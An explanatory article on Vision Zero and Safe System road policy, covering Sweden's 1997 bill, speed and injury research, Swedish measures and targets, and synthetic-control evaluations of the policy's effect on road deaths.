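# Vision Zero and Safe System road policy: results across countries

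## What Vision Zero and the Safe System are

Vision Zero is the policy goal that no one should die or suffer a serious injury in road traffic. Sweden's parliament adopted it on 9 October 1997, based on Government Bill 1996/97:137. The Safe System is the general name for the approach behind the goal, in which road managers expect people to make mistakes and design roads, vehicles and speeds so that the mistakes do not kill. Many countries and cities have since adopted one or the other, as have the European Union and, in a weaker form, the United Nations. People often use the two names as synonyms, which is unfortunate because a government can announce the goal without building any of the system, and engineers can build much of the system without adopting the goal.

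### The older view

The older view of road safety is that crashes are the fault of road users. Swedish law in 1997 was typical. The Road Traffic Ordinance required every road user to take whatever care the circumstances called for, but road and car designers had no comparable duty. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999), a paper for a traffic-enforcement conference in Melbourne, argues that if road users must behave so as to avoid accidents, then every accident shows that at least one of them broke the rule. The courts can always act, so nobody has much reason to ask why a small mistake led to a death.

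Policy followed the same logic and tried to correct the people who erred. Sweden's national programme for 1995 to 2000 had objectives such as fewer drunk drivers at police checks, fewer speed violations and more cyclists in helmets. Specialists use the term "safety performance indicators" for measured conditions like these that have a known link to deaths. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an English extract from the ministry memorandum that preceded the bill, described a similar view among the public. Very few Swedes accepted road deaths, but most blamed them on individuals who could not or would not behave, and many opposed general measures such as lower speed limits.

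The older view had some merit. Tingvall and Haworth themselves thought that measures against speeding and drink-driving accounted for most of the progress that the Australian state of Victoria made in the early 1990s. But Belin and colleagues were troubled by the contrast with other kinds of transport, whose developers had started from the premise that no accident should seriously hurt anyone. In Sweden in the early 1990s, 5.8 car drivers died for every billion kilometres travelled, against 0.07 people on the state railways and none on commercial airlines. Safety philosophy cannot explain the whole gap between car drivers and rail travellers, which was roughly eighty to one. Trains also run on rails and have professional drivers, and Belin and colleagues acknowledged the difference in drivers. Still, the comparison made it hard to treat road deaths as a natural consequence of travel.

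### What the 1997 bill changed

The idea came from a group of experts at the Swedish Road Administration, under its director of road safety, Claes Tingvall. Many people were sceptical when the group first presented it in 1995, according to *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, the official account by Trafikverket, the agency that later absorbed the Road Administration. The communications minister, Ines Uusmann, took up the idea. Her ministry published the memorandum in 1997, and parliament passed the bill that autumn by a large majority.

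The ministry based Vision Zero on the claim that deaths and serious injuries on the roads can never be ethically acceptable. This departed from the ordinary practice of weighing deaths against travel time and money. Swedish analysts, for example, valued the prevention of one death at 12.9 million kronor in 1995 prices and used that figure to judge road investments. Tingvall and Haworth expressed the claim as a rule for designers: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society."

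In practice, a road authority sets speeds at which the road and the vehicles on it can make crashes survivable, rather than first choosing a convenient speed and then reducing the resulting harm as far as the budget allows. A society can still have faster travel if it pays for safer roads, but otherwise it has to slow down.

The ministry's memorandum described zero as a long-term goal and called it "neither possible nor particularly meaningful" to set a date or cost for reaching it. The ministry did not read the rule strictly, which would mean closing nearly every road in the world immediately. The rule therefore guides planning, but the speed of progress still depends on the budget. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, noted that advocates present Vision Zero as more ethically justifiable than its rivals, or even as the only justifiable position. Economists who defend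 cost-benefit analysis have attacked this claim, which is much stronger than a planning rule needs.

The other change concerned responsibility, which Belin and colleagues set out in three steps. System designers always bear ultimate responsibility for the design, operation and use of the road system, and therefore for its level of safety. Road users must follow the rules that the designers set. If users fail to follow them, through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, or if injuries occur anyway, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. This is usually called "shared responsibility", though the designers bear more of it than users do. Drivers keep all their old duties, but a driver's failure to meet them no longer relieves the designers of responsibility.

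The government's definition of a system designer included road authorities, vehicle makers and transport companies, as well as those responsible for regulation, education, policing, rescue and medical care. Belin and Tillgren observed in *Vision Zero*, a study of the legislation between 1997 and 2009, that this definition leaves out hardly anyone except the individual road user.

This duty was so broad that it proved very hard to write into law. An official inquiry proposed a general statute in 2000, but the government did not enact it. Three more inquiries had pointed to the same gap by 2008. Sweden eventually passed an act, prompted by an EU directive, that obliges the state road authority to work continuously to prevent serious injuries on the trans-European network, which makes up about 20% of the national road network and carries 62% of the traffic. It also issued an ordinance on the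 safety of government cars. Belin and Tillgren considered calling this a classic implementation failure but hesitated, partly because the state had pressed designers by softer means, such as publishing crash-test ratings for new cars. Belin had helped to write the 1997 text and so might be lenient, but the facts support both the criticism and the hesitation. For most designers, the responsibility set out in 1997 was moral and political and did not become a legal liability.

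### A target, a principle and a package

"Vision Zero" can mean a numerical target, a way of designing roads, or the measures a government took, so the claim that Vision Zero worked can mean three different things.

Tingvall and Haworth said that the zero in Vision Zero was not a target in the ordinary sense, because it had no date. They wanted it to describe the end state that planners use to choose their measures. Governments have found it difficult to manage a road agency with an undated zero, so they add interim targets, which are numerical reductions to reach by a set date. Sweden's parliament soon set a target of at least 50% fewer deaths in 2007 than in 1996, as its transport committee (Trafikutskottet) recorded in *Trafiksäkerhet m.m*.

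The design principle is that people will keep making mistakes, so the road system must be built to allow for them. It leads mainly to forgiving design, which limits the harm once a road user has made a mistake. The standard example is a barrier between opposing lanes, where a tired driver who drifts hits a steel cable instead of an oncoming lorry. Measures that prevent mistakes, such as better lighting or warning signs, are useful but not forgiving in this sense. Tingvall and Haworth remarked that a safe intersection might even have more accidents than a less safe one, provided that none of them could do lasting harm. The number of crashes is therefore the wrong measure of a forgiving design.

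The package of measures is whatever an adopting government does, and it is always a mixture. Even Tingvall and Haworth's programme for Victoria ranged from traffic calming and roadside barriers to seat-belt interlocks, alcohol interlocks and speed limiters in cars, with pressure on companies and public bodies to buy safer vehicles. Some of these measures are forgiving, but an alcohol interlock, which keeps a drunk driver from starting the car, is closer to automated enforcement. Belin and colleagues also kept police surveillance and information campaigns, at least for the transition. A fall in deaths after adoption might therefore come from the ambition of the target, the redesign of roads, or speed cameras that the country would have installed anyway.

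### What the human body can take

Vision Zero bases its design limits on what the human body can tolerate. Belin and colleagues explained this with two curves plotted against the violence of a crash. One curve shows the number of crashes at each level of violence, with many mild crashes and very few violent ones. The other shows the risk of lasting injury, which stays near zero for mild crashes and then climbs steeply. Serious injuries occur where the curves overlap. Lower speeds shift the crash curve towards the mild end, while belts, helmets and better car bodies shift the injury curve towards the violent end. Rescue and medical care reduce the harm in the remaining overlap.

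Speed matters most because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A car at 50 km/h carries 2.8 times the energy of the same car at 30 km/h. A falling person reaches 30 km/h after a drop of about 3.5 metres and 50 km/h after nearly 10 metres.

Tingvall and Haworth proposed maximum travel speeds for four kinds of road, assuming that cars match the best current design and everyone in them wears a seat belt.

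| Where the road allows | Maximum travel speed |
|---|---|
| Conflicts between cars and pedestrians | 30 km/h |
| Side impacts between cars, as at intersections | 50 km/h |
| Head-on impacts between cars | 70 km/h |
| No side or head-on impact, only impact with the infrastructure | 100 km/h or more |

Side impacts get the lower limit because a door has far less crushable structure than a bonnet. An ordinary two-lane country road with a 90 km/h limit and only a painted centre line does not meet the table's limits, so the authority must either separate the directions or lower the speed to 70. The two car-to-car figures were engineering judgements about what well-designed cars could be expected to withstand. They do not cover collisions with lorries, and Tingvall and Haworth doubted that any car could protect its occupants in such a collision above a certain speed.

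There is now much more evidence on pedestrians, and the estimates have changed. Older studies put the risk of death at an impact speed of 60 km/h at 80 to 90%. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled the studies with usable data, fifteen of which covered deaths, and estimated the following average risks.

| Impact speed | Risk that the pedestrian dies |
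|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5% |
| 40 km/h | 13% |
| 50 km/h | 29% |
| 59 km/h | 50% |
| 80 km/h | 90% |

The older curves showed higher risks mainly because of how researchers had collected their cases. Investigators are more likely to attend severe crashes, and records of those crashes are more likely to be kept. If 10 in 100 pedestrian crashes in a country are fatal but the sample contains 3 deaths in 20 crashes, the estimated risk will be too high at every speed. A 2011 review by Rosén and colleagues corrected for this and put the risk at 60 km/h at about 20%. Hussain and colleagues found that correction made little difference in their own data, and they doubted that the available weights were accurate. Estimates of 20% and 50% at the same speed are far apart, so the pooled curve is best treated as a central estimate. It also averages over ages and vehicle types.

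The evidence still supports the 30 km/h rule because the goal is to prevent serious injury as well as death. If death were the only concern, the revision would weaken the case somewhat, since 40 km/h now looks less lethal than planners once believed. But one earlier review cited by Hussain and colleagues put the median impact speed at 31 km/h for injuries of the third grade on a six-grade scale, although its curves were partly theoretical. At 30 km/h, then, most pedestrians survive, but a fair number are badly hurt. These figures are for speed at impact, which is lower than the speed of travel if the driver brakes first.

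### From mean speed to deaths

Injury curves describe a single crash. To judge a speed limit or a camera programme one needs to know what happens to deaths across a whole road when traffic slows a little, and for this researchers use the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson set out in its standard form in 2004:

deaths after = deaths before × (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)^k

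Nilsson used physics to derive exponents of 4 for fatal accidents, 3 for fatal and serious accidents together, and 2 for all injury accidents. The exponent for deaths should be somewhat above 4, since slower traffic reduces both the number of fatal accidents and the number of deaths in each. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) fitted the model to 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that it described them well, with separate versions for urban and rural roads. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used studies with data from after 2000 to check whether safer cars had weakened the relationship, and found no weakening. The best exponents were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents.

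Suppose that mean speed on a road falls from 90 to 80 km/h, which adds 50 seconds to a ten-kilometre trip. The speed ratio is 0.889, and 0.889 to the power 5.5 is 0.52, so deaths should fall by about 48%. With Nilsson's exponent of 4, fatal accidents fall by 38%. Elvik and colleagues also tested an exponential model, in which the effect depends on the difference between the two speeds rather than their ratio. With their coefficient of 0.08, the multiplier is e^(−0.8), or 0.45, a fall of 55%.

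Mean speed can fall by less than the speed limit, however. When Norway cut the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on 393 km of road, mean speed fell only from 85.1 to 82.2 km/h. For that change in mean speed, the power model predicts 17% fewer deaths and 13% fewer injury accidents. The recorded falls were 22% and 12%. This match is weak evidence for the model, because there were few deaths and Elvik and colleagues had used this case, among others, to estimate the model's exponents.

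The model's exponent for deaths comes from just 18 estimates, and the results for initial speeds above 100 km/h are implausible. They imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues therefore preferred the results for initial speeds of 95 km/h or less. Within that range the model is as well supported as anything in road safety, and it applies whether drivers slow down because of a narrower street or a camera.

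### Two ways to state a death rate

Comparisons between countries use two rates. The mortality rate is the number of road deaths per million inhabitants in a year. Fatality risk is the number of road deaths per billion kilometres travelled by vehicles or by passengers, and it should be clear which is meant.

Mortality rate and fatality risk can rank the same two countries in opposite orders. For example, two hypothetical countries might each have 10 million people. In the first, vehicles cover 150 billion kilometres a year and 750 people die on the roads. In the second, where most people take the train, vehicles cover 50 billion kilometres and 400 people die. The first country has the higher mortality rate, at 75 deaths per million people against 40, but the lower fatality risk, at 5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres against 8. Its roads are safer per kilometre driven, but its inhabitants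 are more likely to die on them because they drive so much more.

Mortality is the better measure of the size of the health problem, while fatality risk more closely reflects the quality of the roads, vehicles and driving. Both can mislead about policy. A recession or a rise in petrol prices lowers mortality by reducing travel, without any change to the roads. Fatality risk depends on how people travel. Per kilometre, Swedish cyclists in the early 1990s died at more than three times the rate of car drivers, and pedestrians at more than seven times, so fatality risk may rise in a city that persuades people to walk or cycle instead of driving. Small countries and cities have too few deaths each year to analyse, so their researchers often count deaths and serious injuries together.

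### Who adopted it, and when

Dutch researchers published Sustainable Safety in 1992, before Sweden adopted Vision Zero. Their programme used much the same design principle but had no zero target. Norway adopted the Swedish goal in its national transport plan for 2002 to 2011, and by the time of Elvebakk's 2005 report it was the basis of the country's road safety policy. Australia's transport ministers endorsed the Safe System in 2004, five years after Tingvall and Haworth made the case in Melbourne. Sweden's parliament reaffirmed Vision Zero in 2004, but a reorganisation of the transport agencies around 2010 left it unclear who was in charge until 2016, when the government renewed its commitment and gave Trafikverket the lead.

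International bodies set targets later, and their short-term targets were less ambitious. In 2011 the European Commission aimed to move close to zero road deaths by 2050, and it later added an interim target of halving deaths and serious injuries between 2020 and 2030. The UN General Assembly proclaimed 2011 to 2020 a Decade of Action for Road Safety, with the aim of stabilising and then reducing the forecast number of road deaths worldwide. In 2020 it proclaimed a second decade, to 2030, with a target of reducing road deaths and injuries by at least 50%.

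## What Sweden changed and what happened to road deaths

Swedish road deaths had been falling for about thirty years when parliament adopted Vision Zero. They peaked at 1,313 in both 1965 and 1966, according to *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021), a country profile by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. By 1990 they had fallen to 772, an average drop of 2.2% a year. The average annual fall was then 2.6% in the 1990s, 7.7% in the 2000s and 1.8% from 2010 to 2025. The last column below comes from the official statistics, Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). Smaller groups, such as moped riders and people in lorries, appear only in the total.

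| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road deaths | 772 | 591 | 266 | 204 | 203 |
| Car occupants | 468 | 393 | 151 | 106 | 99 |
| Pedestrians | 134 | 73 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Cyclists | 68 | 47 | 21 | 18 | 25 |
| Motorcyclists | 46 | 39 | 37 | 30 | 28 |
| Deaths per million inhabitants | 91 | 67 | 28 | 20 | 19 |

The 2025 total was the lowest since the Second World War, though only by one death. Sweden recorded 210, 227, 229 and 213 road deaths in the previous four years. Differences of this size mean little. Trafikverket's annual review of road safety, *Analys av trafiksäkerhetsutvecklingen 2023* (Hurtig, 2024), notes that random variation alone can move the yearly number by up to 15%.

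The 2000s were the exceptional decade, with fatality risk falling from 8.5 to 3.5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres even as traffic grew by 11%. Deaths fell by 325, and car occupants accounted for 242 of that fall. New barriers on country roads, which mainly protect car occupants, cannot explain the whole fall, because deaths fell by 59% both on urban streets (from 162 to 67) and on rural roads other than motorways (from 404 to 167). Safer cars may be part of the explanation. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*, a summary of a later annual review, credits them together with better roads for the long decline in car-occupant deaths.

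### The sudden fall before 2010

More than half of the fall in road deaths came in the decade's last three years. Deaths averaged about 440 a year from 2006 to 2008 and then dropped to 266 in 2010, which is faster than any road-building programme could have reduced them.

Part of the drop comes from a change in counting. Sweden has excluded suicides from its official road deaths since 2010, and Trafikanalys (2026) put these suicides at an average of 28 a year. If the earlier totals included about as many suicides, the change explains roughly a sixth of the drop.

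The drop also coincided with the financial crisis and the recession that followed. Hurtig listed business cycles, along with traffic growth, demography and weather, among the outside forces that affect road deaths regardless of what road authorities do. In a recession people drive less, and they may cut more dangerous driving the most, such as trips by young drivers. The Swedish figures don't particularly support this second idea, because deaths at ages 18 to 24 fell by 55% between 2000 and 2010, the same percentage as total deaths. But comparing two years a decade apart is a weak test of a change that happened in two or three years.

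Later figures fit the recession explanation better. Deaths averaged 266 a year from 2017 to 2019, with 324 in 2018. The average was the same as the 2010 figure, despite eight years of new barriers, cameras and cars, although traffic had also grown by 10%. One would expect this if the recession had temporarily pushed deaths below their trend, but an unusually lucky 2010 would produce the same pattern, and the national totals cannot separate the two explanations. It would be a mistake to credit policy with the whole fall to 2010, or to treat the flat years afterwards as proof that it had stopped working.

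### Three interim targets

The first interim target was to halve deaths between 1996 and 2007. Sweden missed it by a wide margin. Deaths averaged about 440 a year from 2006 to 2008, which was more than half of even the 1990 total of 772, and fewer people died in 1996 than in 1990.

In 2009 Sweden's parliament set a new target of halving road deaths between 2007 and 2020, to at most 220. Sweden met the target with 204 deaths in 2020, helped by a 7% fall in driving during the pandemic. Fatality risk hardly changed from 2019, and at that year's traffic level the 2020 risk would have produced about 220 deaths. It also helped that Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths after the base years. Including the 28 suicides would bring the 2020 total to about 232. Deaths rose above 220 again in 2022 and 2023. The 2020 total was also far above the maximum of 133 implied by a stricter EU ambition.

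In 2020 the government set the current target, which is to halve annual deaths from the 2017–2019 average of 266 to at most 133 by 2030 and to cut serious injuries by at least 25%. Including 2018, a bad year, raised the base and made the target easier to meet, but Sweden is still behind. Trafikanalys calculated, from a preliminary count of 208 deaths in 2025, that deaths had fallen by 3.4% a year since the base period and would now have to fall by 8.6% a year. The final count of 203 lowers the required rate to about 8.1%. Sweden has achieved a similar rate only in the 2000s, when the recession may have helped.

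### Barriers between opposing lanes

The best-known Swedish measure is the 2+1 road, which has three lanes and usually a cable barrier between the directions. The middle lane alternates between the two directions. Drivers wait to overtake until their side has two lanes, so they don't need to pull out into oncoming traffic. The cable stops vehicles that drift toward the opposite lanes.

Much of the appeal is that the state does not have to build a new road. Eveby and Håkansson (2024) write in *Vision Zero: Revisiting What Sweden Means by Vision Zero*, an account of the main Swedish measures, that an ordinary road 13 metres wide can become a 2+1 road within its existing width. But a continuous barrier blocks left turns, so engineers must provide another way to make them. Pedestrians and cyclists also need a separate path because the shoulder they used has become part of a lane or disappeared,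 and Eveby and Håkansson concede that planners sometimes neglect this.

Head-on crashes are uncommon but extremely violent. Hurtig found that they caused less than a sixth of the serious injuries among car occupants but almost half of the deaths. A barrier that prevents them can therefore save many lives while barely changing the total number of crashes or injuries. A barrier programme would look like a poor investment if it were judged by all injuries.

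By 2020, 85% of the traffic on state roads with limits of 90 to 120 km/h was on roads with a median barrier, and the share was still 85% in 2024. Trafikverket's target is 96% by 2030, but rebuilding has fallen behind plan. A programme that ran to 2020 was meant to add barriers to just over 400 km of 90 km/h roads and raise their limit to 100 km/h, but ITF reported that about 270 km were finished.

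Deaths in head-on and overtaking crashes have also stopped falling. There were 50 in 2023, and Hurtig described the level as fairly stable over the previous ten years. This is what one would expect if the busiest fast roads already had barriers and few others were getting them, but it isn't proof, because the amount of traffic and the mix of vehicles also changed. Heavy lorries are a particular difficulty because their mass makes a collision hard to survive even at moderate speeds. Crashes involving them killed 41 people in 2023, about 18% of all road deaths.

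### Cameras

Sweden had about 2,200 speed cameras in 2020, close to the planned 2,300. Officials prefer to call them road safety cameras. Trafikverket and the police put them on the most dangerous roads and mark each one with a sign, because they aim to lower the mean speed there rather than fine as many people as possible. Fewer than 5% of vehicles exceed the limit at the camera sites. Eveby and Håkansson add that more than 70% of Swedes have viewed the cameras favourably since surveys began in 2006, which is unusual for a speeding measure.

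Drivers are much more likely to speed away from the cameras. In 2020 only 49% of traffic on state roads kept to the speed limit, about the same as when measurements started in 1996 and well short of the 80% goal for 2020. This figure is slightly unfair to the authorities, since lowering a limit makes some drivers speeders even if they drive no faster than before. But ITF found that speeds had not improved since 2012 either. It judged that the cameras help but cover too little of the network.

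Meanwhile, ordinary policing weakened. The number of speeding fines issued by police officers fell sharply between 2011 and 2016 and then levelled off, and roadside breath tests also became less frequent. Cameras replaced some of this enforcement on the roads where they were installed, but the rest of the network was policed less than before. Road design was therefore not the only thing that changed, but Sweden did not increase traditional enforcement.

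### Speed limits that match the road

Sweden based a rule for its rural roads on survivable speeds. Only roads with a median barrier should have a limit above 80 km/h, except where there is little traffic.

Trafikverket began a large review of rural speed limits in 2016 and 2017. It planned to lower the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on about 2,200 km of road by the end of 2020, and to add a barrier and raise the limit on another 400 km. According to ITF, the limit had already been lowered on about 450 km. The same reduction in Norway brought a small drop in mean speed and a useful drop in deaths, and the effect in Sweden may be similar.

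But 80 km/h is still above the 70 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth thought a well-designed car could withstand in a head-on crash. Hurtig called the lower limit only a temporary solution on some busy stretches, until barriers are built. In 2025 about three quarters of road deaths happened outside built-up areas, most often on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h. Deaths on the fastest roads were rare.

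Progress in towns has been slower still. Trafikverket believes a safe town needs a basic speed limit of 40 km/h, and 30 km/h where people regularly mix with cars. By 2030, it wants limits of 30 or 40 km/h on 99% of the length of municipal streets with limits of 30 to 50 km/h. The share was 66% in 2020 and 70% in 2023. To reach 99%, municipalities would have to lower the limit on about 11,000 km of streets, or 1,600 km a year. The length of streets with a 50 km/h limit fell by 93 km in 2023, a pace at which the change would take more than a century.

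### Roundabouts and other junctions

At an ordinary crossroads, one car can drive into another's door at full speed. A roundabout forces everyone to slow down, and crashes there do less harm than crashes at signals or stop signs. Eveby and Håkansson note that a roundabout built for safety is often smaller and tighter than one built to keep cars moving.

Trafikverket grades the junctions on state roads by safety. Crossroads with a limit of 80 km/h or more get the lowest grade. Roundabouts rank among the good ones, as do junctions where a camera or the shape of the road holds traffic to 70 km/h, which is much cheaper than a roundabout. In 2023, 73% of the traffic entering graded junctions used a good or very good one. Trafikverket wants 85% by 2030. Crossing and turning crashes killed 16 people in 2023 and 11 in 2022. They have long accounted for about 10% of road deaths, so deaths at junctions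 have fallen at roughly the same rate as other road deaths.

### Management by objectives

Sweden uses what it calls management by objectives instead of a traditional national road safety plan. Analysts first describe a safe road system in 2050, with almost no deaths, and work backwards to what the system must look like in 2030. They then choose safety performance indicators and use data from crash investigations and hospitals to calculate the level each must reach. If every indicator reaches its level, Sweden should meet its interim target. Each spring Trafikverket presents the results at a conference to the agencies, municipalities and companies that have to act on them.

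| Indicator | 2020 | Latest | Needed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic within the speed limit, state roads | 49% | 54% (2024) | 80% |
| Traffic on roads with a median barrier, state roads with limits of 90–120 km/h | 85% | 85% (2024) | 96% |
| Cyclists wearing a helmet | 43% | 47% (2024) | 80% |
| People in cars wearing a seat belt | 96% | 97% (2023) | 99.5% |

Seat belt use is the indicator closest to its goal, but it still shows why the goals are so strict. Almost everyone wears a seat belt, yet about 30% of the car drivers who died in 2024 were not wearing one. The few people who don't wear one probably take other risks too, but reaching them would still matter far out of proportion to their number.

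This method gives early warning. A government that tracked only deaths could mistake a lucky year for success, whereas the barrier indicator shows that almost nothing has changed since 2020. But nobody is obliged to act on the warning. In a survey of how systematically municipalities work on safe walking and cycling, only 27 of the 187 that answered in 2023 (14%) reached the high level, against a goal of 70%. Municipalities run most urban streets, and no statute makes them answerable for the safety of the streets' design.

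*GNS möte nr 2 2026* (Mörk, 2026), the minutes of the group that coordinates Vision Zero, records the conclusion that several indicators now need to change at a pace that is hard to achieve in practice. A new action plan came out the same month, covering about 40 organisations and more than 300 measures. SAFER (2026), a research centre that contributed to the plan, acknowledged that progress was too slow to meet the 2030 targets.

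### Serious injuries

Sweden's record on serious injuries is much worse than its record on deaths. For the national target, Sweden counts an injury as serious if it leaves a permanent medical impairment of at least 1%. On this scale, losing the outer joint of the ring finger counts as 2%. Because impairments take a long time to establish, analysts predict their number from the injuries that hospitals report.

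The predicted number averaged 3,700 a year from 2017 to 2019, and the target for 2030 is 2,800. The estimates have instead risen, from 4,300 for 2023 to 4,600 for 2024 and about 5,000 for 2025.

Much of this rise probably reflects more complete reporting. Since 2021 a law has required hospitals with emergency care to report traffic injuries to the national database. Hurtig attributed the rise between 2020 and 2023 to this law. He relied on an index that the Transport Agency and VTI, the national road research institute, designed to be less sensitive to reporting. It showed practically the same level of injury before and after the pandemic. But Trafikverket found that the index supported the increase in 2024. The most cautious reading is that serious injuries stayed flat for several years and have recently started to rise.

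By contrast, the police recorded 1,529 severely injured people in 2025, against an average of 2,140 in 2017 to 2019, which would mean that Sweden has already met its target. Trafikanalys does not trust this result, because police reporting has had serious problems since 2013, partly from faulty computer systems and partly because the police gave it a lower priority. The police also use a different definition of injury. Hospital data give a better count of how many people are hurt, but they are a poor guide to change over time.

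### Cyclists and people who fall

Cyclists account for just over half of the serious injuries, and about 80% of their crashes involve no one else. In 2023 about 2,200 people were seriously injured in single-bicycle crashes, compared with 1,600 a year in the base period. Fuller reporting explains some of the increase. Electric scooters, which Sweden counts as bicycles, probably explain some more, because scooter crashes have risen strongly since 2019.

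Over the past fifteen years, deaths among car occupants have fallen by about a third, but cyclist deaths have not fallen. The measures that protected people in cars, such as median barriers and crumple zones, do little for a cyclist who skids on gravel or falls onto a kerb. Cyclists need smooth, well-maintained surfaces, crossings where cars pass slowly, and helmets. Of the 13 electric scooter riders whose deaths Trafikverket studied from 2019 to 2024, 12 had not worn a helmet.

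The government also wants more people to cycle. In a presentation on cycling statistics, Trafikverket (2026) lists the goal of 25% fewer serious injuries alongside a national ambition to double the share of trips by public transport, bicycle and foot in the long run. For serious injuries to fall by a quarter while cycling doubled, the risk per kilometre would have to fall by more than 60%.

These totals exclude falls by pedestrians. The official definition of a road accident requires a vehicle, so slipping on an icy pavement does not count. Falls seriously injured about 3,300 pedestrians in 2023 and about 2,700 in 2025. If Sweden counted them as road accidents, they would be the most common cause of serious injury on its roads. The agencies have agreed on a separate goal of at most 2,300 such injuries in 2030. The number of falls can triple on days when rain turns to frost. The remedy is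 winter maintenance of pavements, which is mostly the responsibility of municipalities.

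## Whether Vision Zero caused Sweden's fall in deaths

Swedish road deaths fell by 55% between 2000 and 2010, but the fall alone doesn't show that Vision Zero caused it. People often give the policy the credit. *Is prevention of suicide worth less*, an article on the value of preventing different kinds of death, calls Vision Zero very successful and attributes to it a fall in traffic deaths of close to 50%. The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers have to estimate the second outcome, called the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it.

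The crudest estimate extends the old trend. Deaths fell by an average of 2.2% a year between the mid-1960s peak and 1990. At that rate, the 591 deaths in 2000 would have fallen to about 396 by 2018, but the actual average for 2017 to 2019 was 266. The old trend would therefore have produced about three fifths of the fall without Vision Zero. Safer cars and the exclusion of suicides from the count probably account for part of the rest. The old trend might also have slowed, because measures such as making seat belts compulsory can't be repeated.

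Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, considers the record of a single country useful for finding large effects that appear soon after a policy. Over longer periods, other shocks also affect the outcome, and their effects become hard to separate from the policy's. Vision Zero is close to the worst case because Sweden introduced its measures gradually over two decades. Regression to the mean is a minor concern, since Sweden adopted the goal after a long decline in deaths rather than a sudden rise.

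### How synthetic control works

Comparing Sweden with similar countries that did not have the policy gives a better estimate of what would have happened without it than comparing Sweden before and after. Drivers in those countries also lived through recessions and bought safer cars, so the comparison removes much of the effect of such changes. But no single country is quite like Sweden, and a researcher who picks one by hand may pick the one that gives the result they want.

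Synthetic control uses a weighted average of several countries instead. An algorithm chooses the weights so that the average follows the treated country, the one with the policy, as closely as possible before the policy starts. From then on the average serves as the counterfactual:

counterfactual rate in year t = w₁ × rate of country 1 in year t + w₂ × rate of country 2 in year t + …

effect in year t = actual rate in year t − counterfactual rate in year t

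In the ordinary version, the weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the synthetic country cannot be safer than the safest country in the pool.

Suppose that country A adopts a road safety policy and countries B and C do not. Their deaths per billion kilometres are as follows.

| | Two years before | One year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Country B | 16 | 12 | 8 |
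| Country C | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Half B and half C | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The mixture matches A exactly in both years before the policy. Afterwards, the mixture's rate is 7 and A's is 6, so the estimated effect is −1. A's rate fell by 4 after the policy, but it would have fallen by 3 anyway.

If A had been much safer to begin with, with rates of 6 and 5 before the policy and 3.5 after it, no average of B and C would match its earlier rates. The closest match would be C alone, and comparing A with C would give an estimated effect of −2.5. That number would not measure the policy's effect, because A was already 2 or 3 below C before the policy. The same problem arises when comparing Sweden with other countries.

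A synthetic control comparison requires more than a close match before the policy. *Synthetic Control Methods for the Evaluation of Single-Unit Interventions in Epidemiology* (Bonander, Humphreys and Degli Esposti, 2021) lists several other conditions. The comparison countries must not adopt a similar policy or be affected by the one being studied. Nobody should respond to the policy before it starts, and no other event should affect one side of the comparison much more than the other. The method also works best when the policy has a clear starting date. Vision Zero fits most of these conditions poorly.

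### The 2021 study

Bonander (2021), in *A (Flexible) Synthetic Control Method for Count Data and Other Nonnegative Outcomes*, developed a version of the method for cases in which the ordinary one fits badly. It still forbids negative weights, so it can never predict a negative number of deaths, but the weights no longer have to sum to one. They minimise

(squared gaps before the policy) + λ × (squared distance from the ordinary weights)

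where a larger λ keeps the weights closer to the ordinary ones. In the invented example, a quarter of B plus a quarter of C gives 6 and 5 before the policy, which is exactly the rate of the safer A. It gives 3.5 afterwards, so the effect of −2.5 disappears.

Bonander applied the method to Sweden, using data from 1970 onwards and nine European comparison countries. He excluded Britain, Norway and the Netherlands because they had adopted similar policies, and some other countries because of problems with their data. Excluding the first three was right, but they have some of the safest roads in Europe and would have been good matches for Sweden. Without them, the ordinary method gives all the weight to Finland.

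mlsynth's *CSCM*, a replication page for a Python software package, gives the results of a run of Bonander's own code. The flexible weights sum to only 0.49, which shows how far below the comparison countries Sweden was. The result is a rate ratio, meaning Sweden's total death rate after the policy divided by the total counterfactual rate. It came to 1.065, with a 95% interval from 0.644 to 1.760. In other words, Sweden's rate was about 6% higher than expected, but the data are compatible with anything from a 36% cut to a 76% increase.

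The interval is so wide partly because the method calculates uncertainty from only two estimates. It splits the years before the policy into two blocks, fits the weights on one block and checks the prediction on the other, then swaps them. This corrects for bias, but a standard 95% interval based on two estimates extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

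An interval of the same relative width would exclude a ratio of one only if the central estimate were below about 0.6. Vision Zero would therefore have had to cut deaths by about 40%, averaged over twenty years, for this test to detect an effect, and few road safety programmes could achieve a cut that large.

### The 2026 reanalysis

*Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (Bonander, Lin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the Swedish case using nine comparison countries and data from 1970 to 2015. It measured fatality risk per billion passenger-kilometres and compared three methods. A negative effect means that Sweden had fewer deaths than expected.

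| Method | Average effect, 1997–2015 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthetic control | −1.39 | 2.88 |
| Augmented synthetic control | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Augmented synthetic control with a Poisson model | 0.25 (95% interval −3.56 to 1.96) | 0.52 |

To measure the prediction errors, Bonander and colleagues tested each year from 1981 to 1994 as a pretend start date for the policy. Each time, they left out all later Swedish data, predicted the next three years and compared the predictions with the actual rates. Vision Zero did not yet exist, so any gap was prediction error.

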